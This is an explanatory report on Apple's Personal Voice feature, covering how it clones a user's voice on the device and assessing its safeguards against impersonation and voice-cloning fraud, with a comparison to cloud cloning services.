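# Apple's Personal Voice and its safeguards against voice cloning

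## What Personal Voice is and whom it serves

Personal Voice is an accessibility feature of the iPhone, iPad and Mac that makes a synthetic copy of the user's voice. The user reads a set of phrases aloud, and the device trains a voice model on the recordings. It can then use that voice to speak whatever the user types. Apple built the feature mainly for people who may lose the ability to speak. When Apple (2023) announced it on 16 May 2023, the company mentioned people recently diagnosed with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die) and people with other conditions that gradually affect speech.

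Personal Voice uses text-to-speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio. The best-known example is Stephen Hawking's synthesiser, which spoke the words and phrases he selected in a robotic voice quite unlike the one he had lost. Later systems, such as Apple's assistant Siri, sound far more natural, but they still use a stock voice that is the same for everyone who picks it. Voice cloning instead makes a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person. The software learns the timbre, accent, intonation and timing of the person's speech from recordings, as the Apple-focused news site 9to5Mac explains in *Everyone should use Personal Voice*. The cloned voice can then speak sentences that the person never said.

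Voice banking is one use of voice cloning. Someone who expects to lose the ability to speak records their voice in advance, so that a synthetic voice can replace it later. Personal Voice is a voice banking tool that works by voice cloning. Voice banking has medical associations and voice cloning often has criminal ones, but the software behind them can be much the same. They differ in who supplies the recordings and who decides what the voice will say.

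### Why people bank their voices, and why many are too late

Before 2023, voice banking took a lot of work. Philip Green, a board member of Team Gleason, a nonprofit for people with ALS, was diagnosed with the disease in 2018 and banked his voice about a year later. Recording the required 1,500 phrases took him weeks. Newman reports in *How Apple's new iPhone feature helps people with ALS preserve their voices* that traditional services cost hundreds of dollars and require hours of recording over several sittings.

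People with a new diagnosis also have much else on their minds than preserving a voice they may need in six months or in four years, Green told Fast Company in an interview quoted by 9to5Mac. He still advises them to do it at once, as "an insurance policy that you hope you won't have to use". Brooke Eby, a Salesforce executive who documents her own ALS on social media, said she constantly hears from others with the disease, "I wish I voice-banked sooner." She said some begin to slur their words quite suddenly and settle for a generic voice, because one made from slurred recordings no longer sounds like them.

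Sometimes there is hardly any time to record a voice between diagnosis and losing it. The same article includes an account by someone whose mother died seven months into her illness. Her voice was one of the first things she lost, and it was mostly gone by the time she was formally diagnosed with ALS, so advice to bank it on diagnosis would have come too late. From cases like this, 9to5Mac concludes in its title that healthy people should make a Personal Voice too, since recording had become so quick.

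These individual accounts show why the length of the recording session matters so much, although they do not establish how many people miss the chance. A person with ALS may be tired, short of breath, or already finding long sentences hard to say, so a task that takes several weeks favors those who are least ill.

ALS is the standard example of a condition that Personal Voice can help with, but there are others. iClarified's *Apple's 'Personal Voice on iPhone' Can Recreate Your Voice* (2023) reports that Apple chose Tristram Ingham for a short film in November 2023. Ingham is a physician and disability advocate from New Zealand who has facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. MacRumors' *Apple Highlights iPhone Feature That Lets You Preserve Your Own Voice* describes how his synthetic voice reads a bedtime story to a young girl in the film. The film is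 an advertisement, so it isn't evidence of how well the voice works from day to day. But it fits what Green said he wanted from his own synthetic voice, which was for his family to hear the man they knew before the diagnosis and not a robot.

Personal Voice needs recordings of the user's own speech, so it offers much less to someone who has already lost the ability to speak. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes Personal Voice as a feature for people at risk of losing their speech, and Live Speech as one for people who cannot speak or who have a speech disability. Live Speech reads typed text aloud and does not require a cloned voice.

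### From setup to a spoken sentence

A user opens the accessibility settings and chooses Personal Voice, then "Create a Personal Voice". AssistiveWare, a maker of communication apps, lists Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode among the requirements. On a Mac, the user must enter the login password before recording, according to Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on Mac*.

The screen then shows randomly chosen phrases to read aloud. According to the iPhone tips site TapSmart, Apple advises users to find a quiet place, speak naturally and keep the device 6 to 12 inches from the mouth. Users can re-record a phrase, or stop and resume later. Those who struggle with full sentences can read three-word phrases instead (Apple, 2025).

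After the user finishes recording, the device builds the voice. This took hours in the version Apple released in 2023. iPhone Life's *How to Use Personal Voice on Your iPhone* shows a progress display with a prompt to charge the phone, then a notification when the voice is ready. The newer version needs ten phrases and takes under a minute.

To speak with a Personal Voice, the user turns on Live Speech, selects the voice in its settings, triple-clicks the iPhone's side button and types. The phone reads the text aloud through its speaker. Live Speech also works during phone calls and calls on FaceTime, Apple's calling service. Because typing is slower than talking, users can save phrases they need often and play them without retyping them. Users who turn on sharing between devices can also type on another device signed in to the same Apple account. An Apple Watch or Vision Pro headset can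 also speak with the voice.

Many people who cannot rely on speech already use an augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) app, which lets them build sentences by typing or by tapping words and symbols. Apple allows these apps to speak with a Personal Voice if the developer adds support and the user gives permission. The user first turns on a setting that lets apps request the voice, then approves each app when it requests access. Spoken, which makes one such app, reports in *Which AAC Apps Support Apple Personal Voice?* that most popular AAC apps now support the feature, including TD Snap, Proloquo and LAMP.

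It is unclear whether Personal Voice will remain available on some dedicated speech devices that are in effect iPads in special housings and can be managed remotely by an administrator. According to Spoken, Apple had said that Personal Voice would not be available on such devices for security reasons, but the manufacturer Tobii Dynavox has confirmed that it works on theirs. Spoken warns users that a later update could remove it. For someone who depends on such a device, that could mean losing their voice a second time.

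### Releases, languages and uses since 2023

Apple released Personal Voice in September 2023 with iOS 17 and macOS Sonoma. At first it worked only in English, and users had to read 150 phrases, or about 15 minutes of audio. That was already a tenth of Green's 1,500 phrases.

Personal Voice had limited uses at first. Brisbin (2023), in *Apple previews new accessibility features, including AI-generated voice clone*, noted that the voice would work with AAC apps but could not be used as Siri's voice. In July 2023, an editor of the AppleVis community site, answering a question in *personal voice with voiceover* (2023), said that as far as they knew, it could not be used with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind users, either.

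Personal Voice is no longer limited to Live Speech and permitted apps, at least on the iPhone. In March 2026, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 made one of iPhone’s wildest, most unique features a lot* (2026) quoted a passage from Apple that lists Live Speech, VoiceOver and Read & Speak (which reads on-screen text aloud) as features that can use a Personal Voice. Apple's Mac guide still describes the old limit. Either the Mac differs, or Apple didn't update that part when it revised the guide.

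Apple has added languages to Personal Voice slowly. Mandarin Chinese joined US English sometime before May 2025, when a reader commenting on MacRumors' *iOS 19 Will Improve iPhone Feature That Lets You Preserve Your Voice* complained that they were the only choices. On 13 May 2025 Apple (2025) announced Mexican Spanish, together with the ten-phrase version. The Mac guide lists only these three languages, so a French or Hindi speaker with ALS cannot use the feature to bank a voice in their own language.

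The date the faster version reached users is less clear. Apple's *New features available with iOS 26* (September 2025) lists it and limits it to devices that support Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. The document marks another item, a digital ID, as coming in a later software update, but does not mark Personal Voice that way. But the user who started the MacRumors forum thread *personal voice 2026 upgrade* wrote that the new version "finally arrived" only with the 26.4 updates in 2026, and only on an M1 Mac and a recent iPad mini, not on several other fairly recent devices.

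The hardware limit may well explain the missing devices, but it does not explain the date. One user's post is weak evidence against Apple's own list, though it is a first-hand report of what appeared on particular machines. The same user found the new voice much better than the old one but still distinguishable from a human speaker.

Apple seems not to have changed Personal Voice in 2026. The accessibility preview that Apple (2026) published on 19 May does not mention it, and neither does a slide of some 260 changes from the company's June keynote, which 9to5Mac's *Apple officially announces iOS 27, the next major iPhone update* (2026) transcribed. The full release notes, reproduced in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* shortly before the launch on 14 September, list more expressive voices for Siri but nothing for Personal Voice. Apple's lists end with phrases like "and more", so it may have made small changes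 that it did not list. The user guide for iOS 27 still includes both Personal Voice and Live Speech.

### The two questions for the safeguards

Apple describes the feature as one for people at risk of losing speech, but anyone with a suitable device who speaks one of the three supported languages can try it, including people with bad intentions. 9to5Mac recommends it as fun to play with "no matter who you are". A voice good enough to reassure Green's family could also deceive them if a stranger typed the words.

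The people who most need Personal Voice are the least able to pass a demanding speech test, which limits how strict its safeguards can be. One MacRumors reader who had tried the original version found 15 minutes of sentences cumbersome, and thought their mother, who had since died, would have struggled to finish. Cutting the task to ten phrases helps such people, but it also means an impostor needs less of someone else's speech.

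Apple's terms, stated in a footnote, allow people to use Personal Voice only to reproduce their own voice, on their device, for personal and noncommercial use. Someone who ignored these terms could try to create a Personal Voice from another person's speech on their own iPhone, either by playing recordings into its microphone or by persuading the victim to read the phrases aloud. Whether this works depends on how difficult the software makes it.

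To misuse a voice that its owner has already created, an attacker needs only access to the unlocked device, to the account that shares the voice with other devices, or to an app that has permission to speak with it. 9to5Mac warned that with older voice banking, a hacker might steal a voice file from the provider's server and make phone calls that sounded just like the customer. Sarah Herrlinger, who leads Apple's accessibility policy, told Fast Company that the company had this kind of risk in mind when it chose to do the processing on the user's own device. That choice removes the provider's server as a place to steal a voice, but an attacker could still use the device, the account or a permitted app.

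## How the device builds the voice

Apple has explained how the original, 150-phrase version of Personal Voice works, mainly in a research article that describes the speech models, their training, the clean-up of users' recordings and a set of listening tests. Li and Ostlund covered the same subjects in *On-device Personal Voice for Accessibility*, a talk they gave for Apple at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023.

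### From text to sound

Personal Voice turns typed text into speech in three stages. The first converts letters into phonemes, the distinct units of sound in a language, such as the h of "hat" and the c of "cat". In English, the same letter can stand for different phonemes, as c does in "cat" and "city", so the later stages work from phonemes instead of letters.

In the second stage, an acoustic model converts the phonemes into a Mel spectrum, a chart of how strong the sound is at each frequency over time, with the frequencies spaced roughly as the human ear tells them apart. The chart captures the timing and melody of a sentence and much of the speaker's timbre. The third stage, the vocoder, turns the chart into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

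Apple based its acoustic model on a published design called FastSpeech2. The encoder processes the phonemes, and variance adapters then predict each phoneme's duration, pitch and energy. The decoder uses the encoder's output and these predictions to produce the Mel spectrum. If someone tends to drag out the last word of a sentence and let its pitch fall, the variance adapters have to learn that habit.

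Apple changed the decoder so that the model could run on a phone. It removed the transformer layers, which compare every position in a sequence with every other and so use a lot of memory on long sequences. It replaced them with dilated convolutions, which each process only a few spaced-apart positions at a time but can be stacked to cover a long stretch of speech with little computation. According to Apple, this sped up both training and speech generation and reduced memory use enough to ship the models on iPhones and iPads.

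The vocoder is a WaveRNN, a neural network that generates the waveform piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. It has to run fast enough to keep up with a conversation.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Fifteen minutes of recordings is far too little to train a neural network from scratch to produce speech, so Apple trained both models in advance on LibriTTS, a public collection of recorded English speech. The cleaned version contains 300 hours from 1,000 speakers with very different accents and styles. Each speaker contributed 18 minutes on average, slightly more than a user of the original Personal Voice recorded.

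During pretraining, the decoder also receives a speaker ID, which identifies whose speech it is reproducing. The ID lets the model learn the features of English speech that all 1,000 speakers share separately from the differences between speakers.

The device then fine-tunes the models on the user's recordings. In the acoustic model, it adjusts only the variance adapters and the decoder. Leaving the encoder unchanged makes sense because two speakers of the same language mostly use the same phonemes and differ in how they pronounce them. In the vocoder, it adjusts every parameter.

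Apple also tried a universal vocoder, which works unchanged for every user and would have saved training time on the device. But with speakers who were not in the training data, it more often produced odd intonation, glitches and noise. Fine-tuning the vocoder as well raised the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' quality ratings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), by an average of 0.43. Apple says fine-tuning can also shrink the model enough for real-time speech. It does not explain how, but a vocoder for one voice can presumably be smaller than one that must handle any voice.

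All this takes a lot of computation for a phone. To speed up the vocoder's training, Apple used a 16-bit number format, which takes half the memory of the usual 32-bit format, and kept the running totals in 32 bits so that rounding errors would not build up. Even so, Apple said the device needed a night to finish the voice. In TechRadar's *Apple is about to make Personal Voice faster and better*, the reviewer remembered waiting almost 24 hours.

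The device had to be locked, charging and connected to Wi-Fi during this time. Apple states that the device uses the connection only to download the pretrained models, not to send the recordings to a server. According to Apple's 2025 accessibility overview, users can also save an encrypted copy of the finished voice to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for use on their other devices. This step is optional and separate from building the voice.

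### Cleaning up the recordings

Users can record wherever they like, so their recordings may contain traffic noise or other people talking nearby. Apple found that the quality of the synthetic voice depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. The device therefore processes them in four steps before training on them.

The device first checks how loud each recording is and how clearly the speech stands out from the background, and rejects those that are too noisy to repair. It then removes general noise from the rest to isolate the speech. Next, a U-Net neural network, which Apple trained to turn noisy Mel spectra into their clean versions, cleans up the Mel spectrum. Finally, a CarGAN network turns the cleaned spectrum back into audio, presumably because the vocoder needs waveforms to train on.

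The synthetic voices scored 0.25 points higher on the MOS scale with this processing than without it. Apple found it particularly helpful for recordings that people inside and outside the company had made on iPhones in everyday conditions.

The clean-up's effect on impaired speech is less clear. A network that has learned the patterns of clean speech might correct a breathy or slurred voice. Some users might welcome that, since it could bring the voice closer to how they sounded before their illness, but others might lose features that make the voice theirs. Apple does not say whether it trained or tested the clean-up on anyone with a speech impairment. As Apple describes them, none of the four steps checks whose speech it is.

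### Apple's listening tests

For its final evaluation, Apple used recordings of 44 adult English speakers, selected at random from different US cities. Each had recorded 10 minutes of speech on an iPhone, about two thirds of what the original product required. The synthetic voices received a mean opinion score (MOS) of 3.68, compared with 3.85 for the original recordings. Listeners also rated how similar each synthetic voice was to the real speaker, from 1 (definitely different) to 5 (definitely the same). The average was 3.8, which Apple describes as close to "somewhat same" (4).

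Recordings of real people on a phone scored 3.85 out of 5 for quality, and the synthetic voices scored 3.68, a gap of 0.17 points. Fine-tuning the vocoder and cleaning up the recordings each brought a gain larger than that gap, but the two gains come from separate comparisons and cannot simply be added together. Apple gives no comparable reference point for similarity. Without a score for two genuine recordings of the same person, it is hard to know how much of the shortfall from 5 is due to the cloning. Apple also does not report the number of listeners or the margin of error.

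The choice of speakers is a more serious limitation. Apple mentions no speech impairment among the 44, and a random selection of adults would include very few people with ALS, if any. The results are therefore a reasonable guide for someone who banks their voice before their speech is affected, but they do not show how good a voice the system can make for someone who already slurs or is too short of breath to read a sentence at a normal pace.

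Researchers have tested other cloning systems with patients. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* describes a 2026 feasibility study with people about to have surgery to remove most or all of their tongue. The researchers cloned each patient's voice from brief recordings made in the clinic, offline on a single computer. They tested the clones with three speaker-verification models, which estimate whether two recordings come from the same person. The clones generally scored within the range for the patient's own recordings and above the range for other people's voices. Apple's similarity test would have been more informative if it had included similar ranges for comparison.

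The same paper cites a comparison by Hyppa-Martin and colleagues that used voices banked by people with ALS. Raters found neural voices more intelligible, more natural and closer to the original speaker than voices made by an older method that joins fragments of recorded speech. These results support Apple's general approach for the people it is meant to serve, but do not establish how well Apple's system works for them.

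Apple's tests also provide little evidence about misuse. The listeners whose ratings averaged 3.8 knew they were comparing voices. Someone who gets an urgent call from a relative has no reason to compare voices and hears the caller over a phone line, so a clone might fool them more easily than the score suggests, but they also know the relative's voice far better than a stranger does. Apple did not test phone calls or listeners who knew the speaker, and it reports no attempt to make a Personal Voice from another person's recordings.

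### The ten-phrase version

The faster version in iOS 26 runs only on devices that support Apple Intelligence. Apple lists the iPhone 15 Pro models, the iPhone 16 and later, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, and iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later. The original version ran on any iPhone from the 12 onward, as Popular Science's *How to clone your voice on your iPhone or Mac* reported, but on iPads and Macs it already required an M1 or later. So the new requirement mainly excludes people with an iPhone 12, 13, 14 or standard 15.

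People with older iPhones can still use the old version of Personal Voice. In November, Karok (2025) reported in an AppleVis forum thread, *interesting observation with personal voice if non-ai enabled phone is used*, that an iPhone 14 Pro Max still asked for 150 phrases and made a worse voice than the new version did. Someone with ALS and a phone of that age therefore has to record for longer and gets a worse voice.

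By then, another user in the thread had made a ten-phrase voice on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The release date is still uncertain, but this shows that the new version had reached at least one iPhone model months before the 26.4 updates, where Starfia, the MacRumors user quoted earlier, thought it first appeared.

Starfia set aside at least half an hour to record the original version, then waited, possibly overnight, for the voice to be ready. With the new version, recording took a few minutes and the voice was ready almost at once. The device still spent a long time processing afterwards, but as Starfia understood it, this only prepared the voice for use on other devices. Another person in the same discussion spent about an hour setting up the original version and found the result "uncanny valley". A week later the voice disappeared from their phone. For that user it was a curiosity, but someone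 who had since lost their speech could not have recorded the voice again.

Most people who compared the two versions preferred the new one. However, one AppleVis user with an iPhone 16 Pro Max wrote that the voice was not smooth and tended to be slow when they flicked left and right, the gesture for moving between items in Apple's screen reader. These opinions come from a handful of posts by people who chose to write about the feature, and nobody appears to have published a controlled listening test of the new version.

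Apple does not appear to have published a technical account of the new version. Its announcement credited "advances in on-device machine learning and artificial intelligence" without further explanation. 9to5Mac concluded from a footnote that Apple Intelligence is responsible for the improvement, but the footnote only identifies the devices that can run the new version, not the model that makes the voice. The scores of 3.68 and 3.8 are for the original system, not the current one.

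The speed suggests that Apple changed the method substantially. The original system spent a night adjusting much of the acoustic model and all of the vocoder, which would be hard to do in under a minute. One known alternative is to adjust far fewer parameters, as Chen, Tan and colleagues (2021) did in *AdaSpeech*. They also pretrained their model on LibriTTS, but adapted it to a new speaker using only 20 sentences, about a minute of speech, and adjusting some 5,000 parameters. They worked at Microsoft on a commercial service that had to store separate parameters for every customer.

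Another possibility is zero-shot cloning, which involves no training on the new speaker. The model takes the text and a short clip of the person's voice, then reads the text in an imitation of that voice. According to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), modern systems need a clip of only 3 to 10 seconds. The researchers used OmniVoice, which its developers had trained on 581,000 hours of speech in many languages, nearly 2,000 times as much as the 300 hours behind the original Personal Voice. At the original pace of 150 phrases in 15 minutes, ten phrases come to about a minute of speech, which would be plenty for either method. Apple has not disclosed which method it uses, if either.

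A system with less audio of the user has to rely more on what it learned from other speakers, and one complaint on AppleVis may reflect this. The user with the iPhone 17 Pro Max, who has a Welsh accent, found the new voice better overall but noticed an American tinge that their old 150-phrase voice did not have. Words such as "status" sounded closer to the US pronunciation. The user suspected the phrases themselves or the restriction to US English, but the original version had the same restriction and matched their accent more closely. Karok also found that the older version picked up a UK accent without trouble. If other users hear the same thing, the shorter recording session has a drawback for people who want to preserve their accent.

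## What each safeguard stops and what it leaves open

### Reading random phrases aloud

The main obstacle to creating a Personal Voice from somebody else's speech is the set of phrases that the user must read aloud from the screen. Personal Voice has no option to import audio. *How to Clone Your Own Voice on an iPhone*, published in September 2023 by AARP, a US organisation for older people, explains that users cannot supply clips from podcasts or social media instead. One of the phrases is "Have you ever sneezed and coughed at the same time?" An ordinary clip of someone speaking is unlikely to contain that sentence, so an attacker who plays one into the microphone will supply the wrong words.

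Apple does not explain what the device does when the words in a recording don't match the prompted phrase. It may reject the recording. Even if it doesn't, a mismatch should have spoiled the result in the original version, which learned a person's pronunciation by matching their recordings to the phonemes of the text they were reading. A podcast clip played in place of the sentence about sneezing would have made it learn the wrong sounds. The ten-phrase version may be less affected by mismatches if it copies the general character of a voice from a short sample. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether replayed recordings work on either version.

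The idea that the random phrases guard against misuse comes from commentators. *Behind Apple's new voice cloning feature*, a post on the Apple-focused site Six Colors, argues that Personal Voice should be harder to abuse than ElevenLabs' online voice cloning, because fifteen minutes of reading random words makes it much harder to clone someone without their knowledge. AARP also counts the reading among Apple's protections. Apple mentions the random choice only as part of the recording procedure. Apple's *Speech*, an overview of its speech features, says on-device learning keeps information private and presents the phrases as the way to collect audio. Apple may well have had impostors in mind, but it doesn't say so there or in its research article.

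Six Colors' argument relied on the length of the session as well as the randomness of its phrases, and iOS 26 removed most of the length. An attacker would need a quarter of an hour and a convincing excuse to get an unsuspecting person to read 150 sentences, but could present ten as a party game. An attacker might also create the requested phrases from existing audio, which would take far less work for ten than for 150. But anyone who can produce arbitrary sentences in the victim's voice already has a clone, and would gain little by making another on an iPhone.

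Apple describes no check on whose voice the device is recording. The Mac's login password, which Apple also requires for resuming an unfinished recording, confirms that someone has access to the computer but not that the person reading aloud owns it. Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on your iPhone, iPad or Mac* states that users can create several voices on each device, so someone could add a second speaker's voice without replacing the first.

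Checking that the speaker's voice matches the owner's would cause problems for the people the feature is meant to serve. The phone may have no earlier sample of the owner's voice, or illness may have changed the voice since the sample was recorded. A strict check could lock out someone whose speech had begun to slur.

### Training on the device

Apple explains much more clearly why it trains the voice on the user's device. Herrlinger told Fast Company that privacy and accessibility are both core values at Apple and that nobody should "have to give up one to get another", as 9to5Mac quotes her. According to Apple, the device also generates the speech, so the sentences a user types do not have to pass through a server either.

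On-device training protects the phone owner's privacy even if that owner has cloned someone else's voice, which makes misuse harder to catch. Apple does not receive the recordings, so it cannot notice that one customer has cloned several people. It does not receive the typed text either, so it cannot trace a fraudulent call to whoever typed it.

After iOS 17 came out, the Mozilla Foundation raised a concern about the recordings used to train a Personal Voice. Em Lewis-Jong, product director of Common Voice, Mozilla's project for collecting donated speech recordings, accepted that Apple protects the finished voice but asked where the training recordings go and whether Apple continues to use them. Apple says elsewhere that it can use speech clips to improve products such as Siri, so Lewis-Jong thought it "would not be a wild assumption" that it was doing the same with Personal Voice recordings.

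According to Apple's research article, the recordings do not go to a server for training. Apple labels the final button for deleting a voice "Delete Voice And Recordings", so the device can evidently keep the recordings after building the voice, and the user can erase them. The *visionOS Software License Agreement*, which covers Apple's Vision Pro headset, says more generally that the design of Apple's devices restricts the company from retrieving information meant to stay on them, unless the user chooses to share it.

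Apple collects audio from some accessibility features if the user agrees. Apple's *Improve Assistive Voice Features & Privacy* (2025) describes an opt-in programme under which the company may keep recordings for up to two years, and longer for some that its staff have graded. The document gives two examples of these features: Vocal Shortcuts, which trigger actions when the user says a chosen phrase, and Voice Control, which operates the device by speech. It does not say whether Personal Voice is included. Nothing in these documents suggests that Apple takes Personal Voice recordings by default, but none of them explicitly rules it out, so Lewis-Jong's question remains open.

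### Access to a finished voice

The device encrypts the finished voice, and Apple says only the user can access it, with Face ID, Touch ID or the device's passcode or password. Live Speech opens on a locked phone, but TapSmart notes it will not speak until the user unlocks the phone. If the user turns on sharing between devices, iCloud stores the voice with end-to-end encryption, so only the user's own devices, and not Apple, can read it. Apple also withholds the voice from a Legacy Contact, the person a user chooses to receive their account data after they die.

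Other companies' apps need the user's permission to use a Personal Voice. *Extend Speech Synthesis with personal and custom voices* (Maloney, 2023), a talk by an engineer on Apple's accessibility team, shows developers how to request it. Before any app can ask, the user must turn on "Allow Apps to Request to Use" in the Personal Voice settings. Otherwise the system automatically denies every request (Dodson, 2024, *Using your Personal Voice in an iOS app*). One developer who had followed Apple's talk got only an error message until they found this switch, according to the forum thread *Personal voice usage is not allowed in apps*.

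With the switch on, the process runs as follows:

1. The app calls a function named `requestPersonalVoiceAuthorization`.
2. The user allows or refuses access, and the system returns the result to the app.
3. If the user has allowed it, the Personal Voice appears in the app's list of available voices, with a label that distinguishes it from the stock ones.
4. The app selects that voice, attaches it to a piece of text and hands both to the system, which speaks the text.

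The app can therefore use the voice without getting the voice model. Fast Company, as quoted by Six Colors, reported that apps cannot access the data behind the voice and can use the voice only while running in the foreground. An app left in the background should not be able to start speaking in the user's voice.

Maloney called the use of a Personal Voice "sensitive" and told developers that it should be primarily for AAC apps, but the authorization request does not enforce this guidance. Dodson wanted the voice for a running app, so that users would hear themselves say when to walk and when to run. He also found the controls for withdrawing permission slightly confusing. A user can turn off access for one app or for all of them, but an individual app's switch may still appear to be on after the user turns off access for all.

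Apple also says that permitted apps cannot capture speech from a Personal Voice. With stock voices, an app can receive the synthetic speech as audio data and save it, as a developer describes doing in *AVSpeechSynthesizer system voices (SLA clarification)*. Personal Voice appears to block this, based on an August 2023 post in *Posts under Speech tag*, a section of Apple's developer forum. The post's author had tried to use their Personal Voice in the background. According to the system message they quoted, the speech was not provided as audio data and was sent to the normal sound output instead. However, *Personal Voice Generator*, Kao's App Store listing for an iOS 17 app, advertises saving Personal Voice speech as an audio file, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's statement.

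All these controls depend on the operating system working as intended. Apple does not appear to have announced a fix for any security flaw in Personal Voice itself, but it has fixed flaws in related parts of the system. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.1 and iPadOS 18.1* (2024) lists an Accessibility flaw that might have let someone holding a locked device see sensitive information. *CVE-2025-43516* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a Voice Control flaw on the Mac that might have let one user transcribe another's activity, and gives it a low severity score of 3.3. Apple does not discuss security problems until it has investigated them and any fix is available, so the lack of a published flaw in Personal Voice is only mildly reassuring.

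### What the licence allows

The visionOS licence limits Personal Voice to the user's own voice and to personal, noncommercial use. It forbids any other use, including recording or publishing the voice in a commercial, nonprofit or "public sharing" context. The iOS 18 licence, as quoted by the developer who asked about stock voices, had the same restriction, and Apple's current Mac guide still includes the basic limits. The visionOS licence also prohibits using Apple's software to defraud, harass or defame anyone, and disclaims Apple's responsibility if a user does so.

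These terms make clear that cloning another person's voice is a breach, which could matter in a later dispute. They are unlikely to deter a fraudster, who already risks much more serious consequences than those for breaching a software licence.

The restrictions on commercial use and public sharing could be a bigger problem for honest users. Lewis-Jong recalled a professor who was about to lose her voice to illness and wanted to keep lecturing in it. She was using another text-to-speech system, but a lecturer who did the same with Personal Voice would arguably be using it commercially. Dodson ended his tutorial with a clip of his own Personal Voice, which looks like public sharing. There is no sign that Apple pursues such cases, and it would be strange if it did, but people who depend on the voice at work have to rely on Apple not enforcing its restrictions.

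### Five attempts at misuse

James Lee, chief operating officer of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit, told AARP in 2023 that someone with bad intentions could misuse a Personal Voice only if they controlled the device. He called this "a risk, but a pretty low risk". At the time, making a voice took 150 phrases. Popular Science was less careful, telling readers that Apple's protections would stop anyone from using the technology to impersonate them in calls or recordings.

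Personal Voice's safeguards work best against a stranger who has clips of the victim from the internet. The stranger cannot import the clips, and the clips are very unlikely to contain the phrases the user is asked to read. The victim is not much safer overall, though, because the stranger would use another tool. Lee said that criminals using other tools can copy a voice from as little as three or four seconds of audio, and that the result needs only to be "close enough".

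**A relative who knows the passcode** has the control of the device that Lee described. They can unlock the phone, open Live Speech and type whatever they like. They can also call another family member from the victim's number, and TapSmart says the speech plays at the other end as if the user were really talking. None of Apple's safeguards is designed to tell the relative from the owner once the phone accepts the passcode.

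The relative may also be able to take the original recordings. Popular Science reported that users can export them, and Nerdschalk's guide to iOS 17 lists an "Export Voice Recordings" option. Apple's instructions don't mention it, and it isn't clear whether the ten-phrase version still offers it. If it does, the relative could copy clean recordings of the victim's voice and upload them to a cloning service, where Apple's controls don't apply.

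Lee's assessment of "pretty low risk" seems right for most people, but less so for some of the people Apple built the feature for. ALS weakens the hands as well as the voice, so a person with the disease may need a relative or paid carer to operate the phone and may have to share the passcode with them. Changing the passcode later would protect the device but would not recover any recordings already exported.

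**A malicious app** would have to persuade the user to let apps request access to Personal Voice, and then to grant its own request. Even then, it could speak only while in the foreground, where the user would probably hear it. It could still say something the user never typed. Apple says, in a passage about iOS 26 quoted by 9to5Mac, that permitted apps can speak through the device's speaker or during calls. It would be worse if an app secretly saved the speech and sent it elsewhere. Apple says this is impossible, but Kao's listing is a reason to want an independent test. For now, users would be wise to grant access only to apps they need for communication.

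A breach of Apple's servers should expose no copy of the voice if the user never turned on sharing. If they did, end-to-end encryption should keep the thief from reading the stolen data. Apple mentions this encryption only for the Personal Voice and does not say whether that includes the recordings, which Nerdschalk describes as syncing along with the voice. An attacker who took over the user's Apple Account and managed to connect their own device would be a more serious threat than one who broke into the server, because sharing puts the voice on the account's other devices.

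No permission setting can stop someone from recording a Personal Voice as it plays through a phone's loudspeaker. The recording contains only the sentences the user chose to speak, but Lee estimates that a few seconds would be enough to make a new clone with another tool. Natural speech can be recorded and cloned in the same way, so Personal Voice adds little risk for someone who still talks. For someone who has lost their speech, each use of the synthetic voice in public gives others a new chance to clone it, although old videos and voicemails may already have made that possible.

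A watermark, a hidden signal that identifies audio as synthetic, could help investigators in this last case if it survived the recording. Apple's support article and research article mention neither a watermark in Personal Voice nor a notice telling listeners that the voice is synthetic. A spoken notice on every call would warn potential fraud victims, but it would also interrupt people who use the voice to talk to their families. A watermark wouldn't interrupt them, but the person answering the phone would need software to detect it.

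## How cloud voice-cloning services compare

Cloud services clone voices on the provider's computers, usually from audio that the customer uploads. ElevenLabs, whose tools millions of people use, tells software developers that its service extracts a voice's timbre, cadence and pronunciation from the uploaded recordings and stores them under a voice ID. When the customer sends text with that ID, the service returns audio in the cloned voice.

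ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes two methods. Instant cloning imitates the uploaded clip without training, while professional cloning fine-tunes the model on the recordings, much as the original Personal Voice did. The company's guide *Instant Voice Cloning* recommends 30 minutes to three hours of audio for a professional clone and one to two minutes for an instant one, although instant cloning accepts as little as ten seconds.

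Customers cannot download the clone itself, but they can let other software generate speech with it by supplying an access key. The generated speech is easier to export. Speechify, another service, lets paying customers save it as an MP3 or WAV file, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the US consumer group sent to regulators in July. Anyone with the file can email it, post it online or play it over the phone without using the service again. Apple tries to prevent this by letting permitted apps speak with a Personal Voice but not capture the audio.

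### Documented harm

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received recorded calls in which Joe Biden seemed to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. A political consultant and a magician had made the voice with ElevenLabs, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) US Senate testimony for the nonprofit Consumer Reports. NBC Miami reports that the consultant received a $6 million fine. Recordings of a president are easy to find, and a service that accepts uploads and returns files suits a mass phone campaign far better than Personal Voice does.

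A fake can also target someone who isn't famous. In Maryland, a high school's athletic director reportedly used voice cloning to fake a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor performance. Claburn reports in The Register that police arrested the athletic director. Neither account names the tool.

Family emergency scams are harder to document. Consumer Reports collected stories from its members. One member in New York went to the bank for $5,000 after a caller posing as their grandson said he had crashed his car. The teller said it was a scam, but the member was so sure of the voice that they didn't believe the teller. Such stories show that a voice on the phone can convince a relative, but not that software made the voice, since scammers posed as grandchildren long before voice cloning was available.

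Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how common cloned-voice scams are. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites $3.5 billion in reported US losses in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of impersonation scam. A 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, cited by IT Brew, found that 25% of 7,000 people had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. That result depends on victims knowing that the voice was synthetic, which most would have no way to check.

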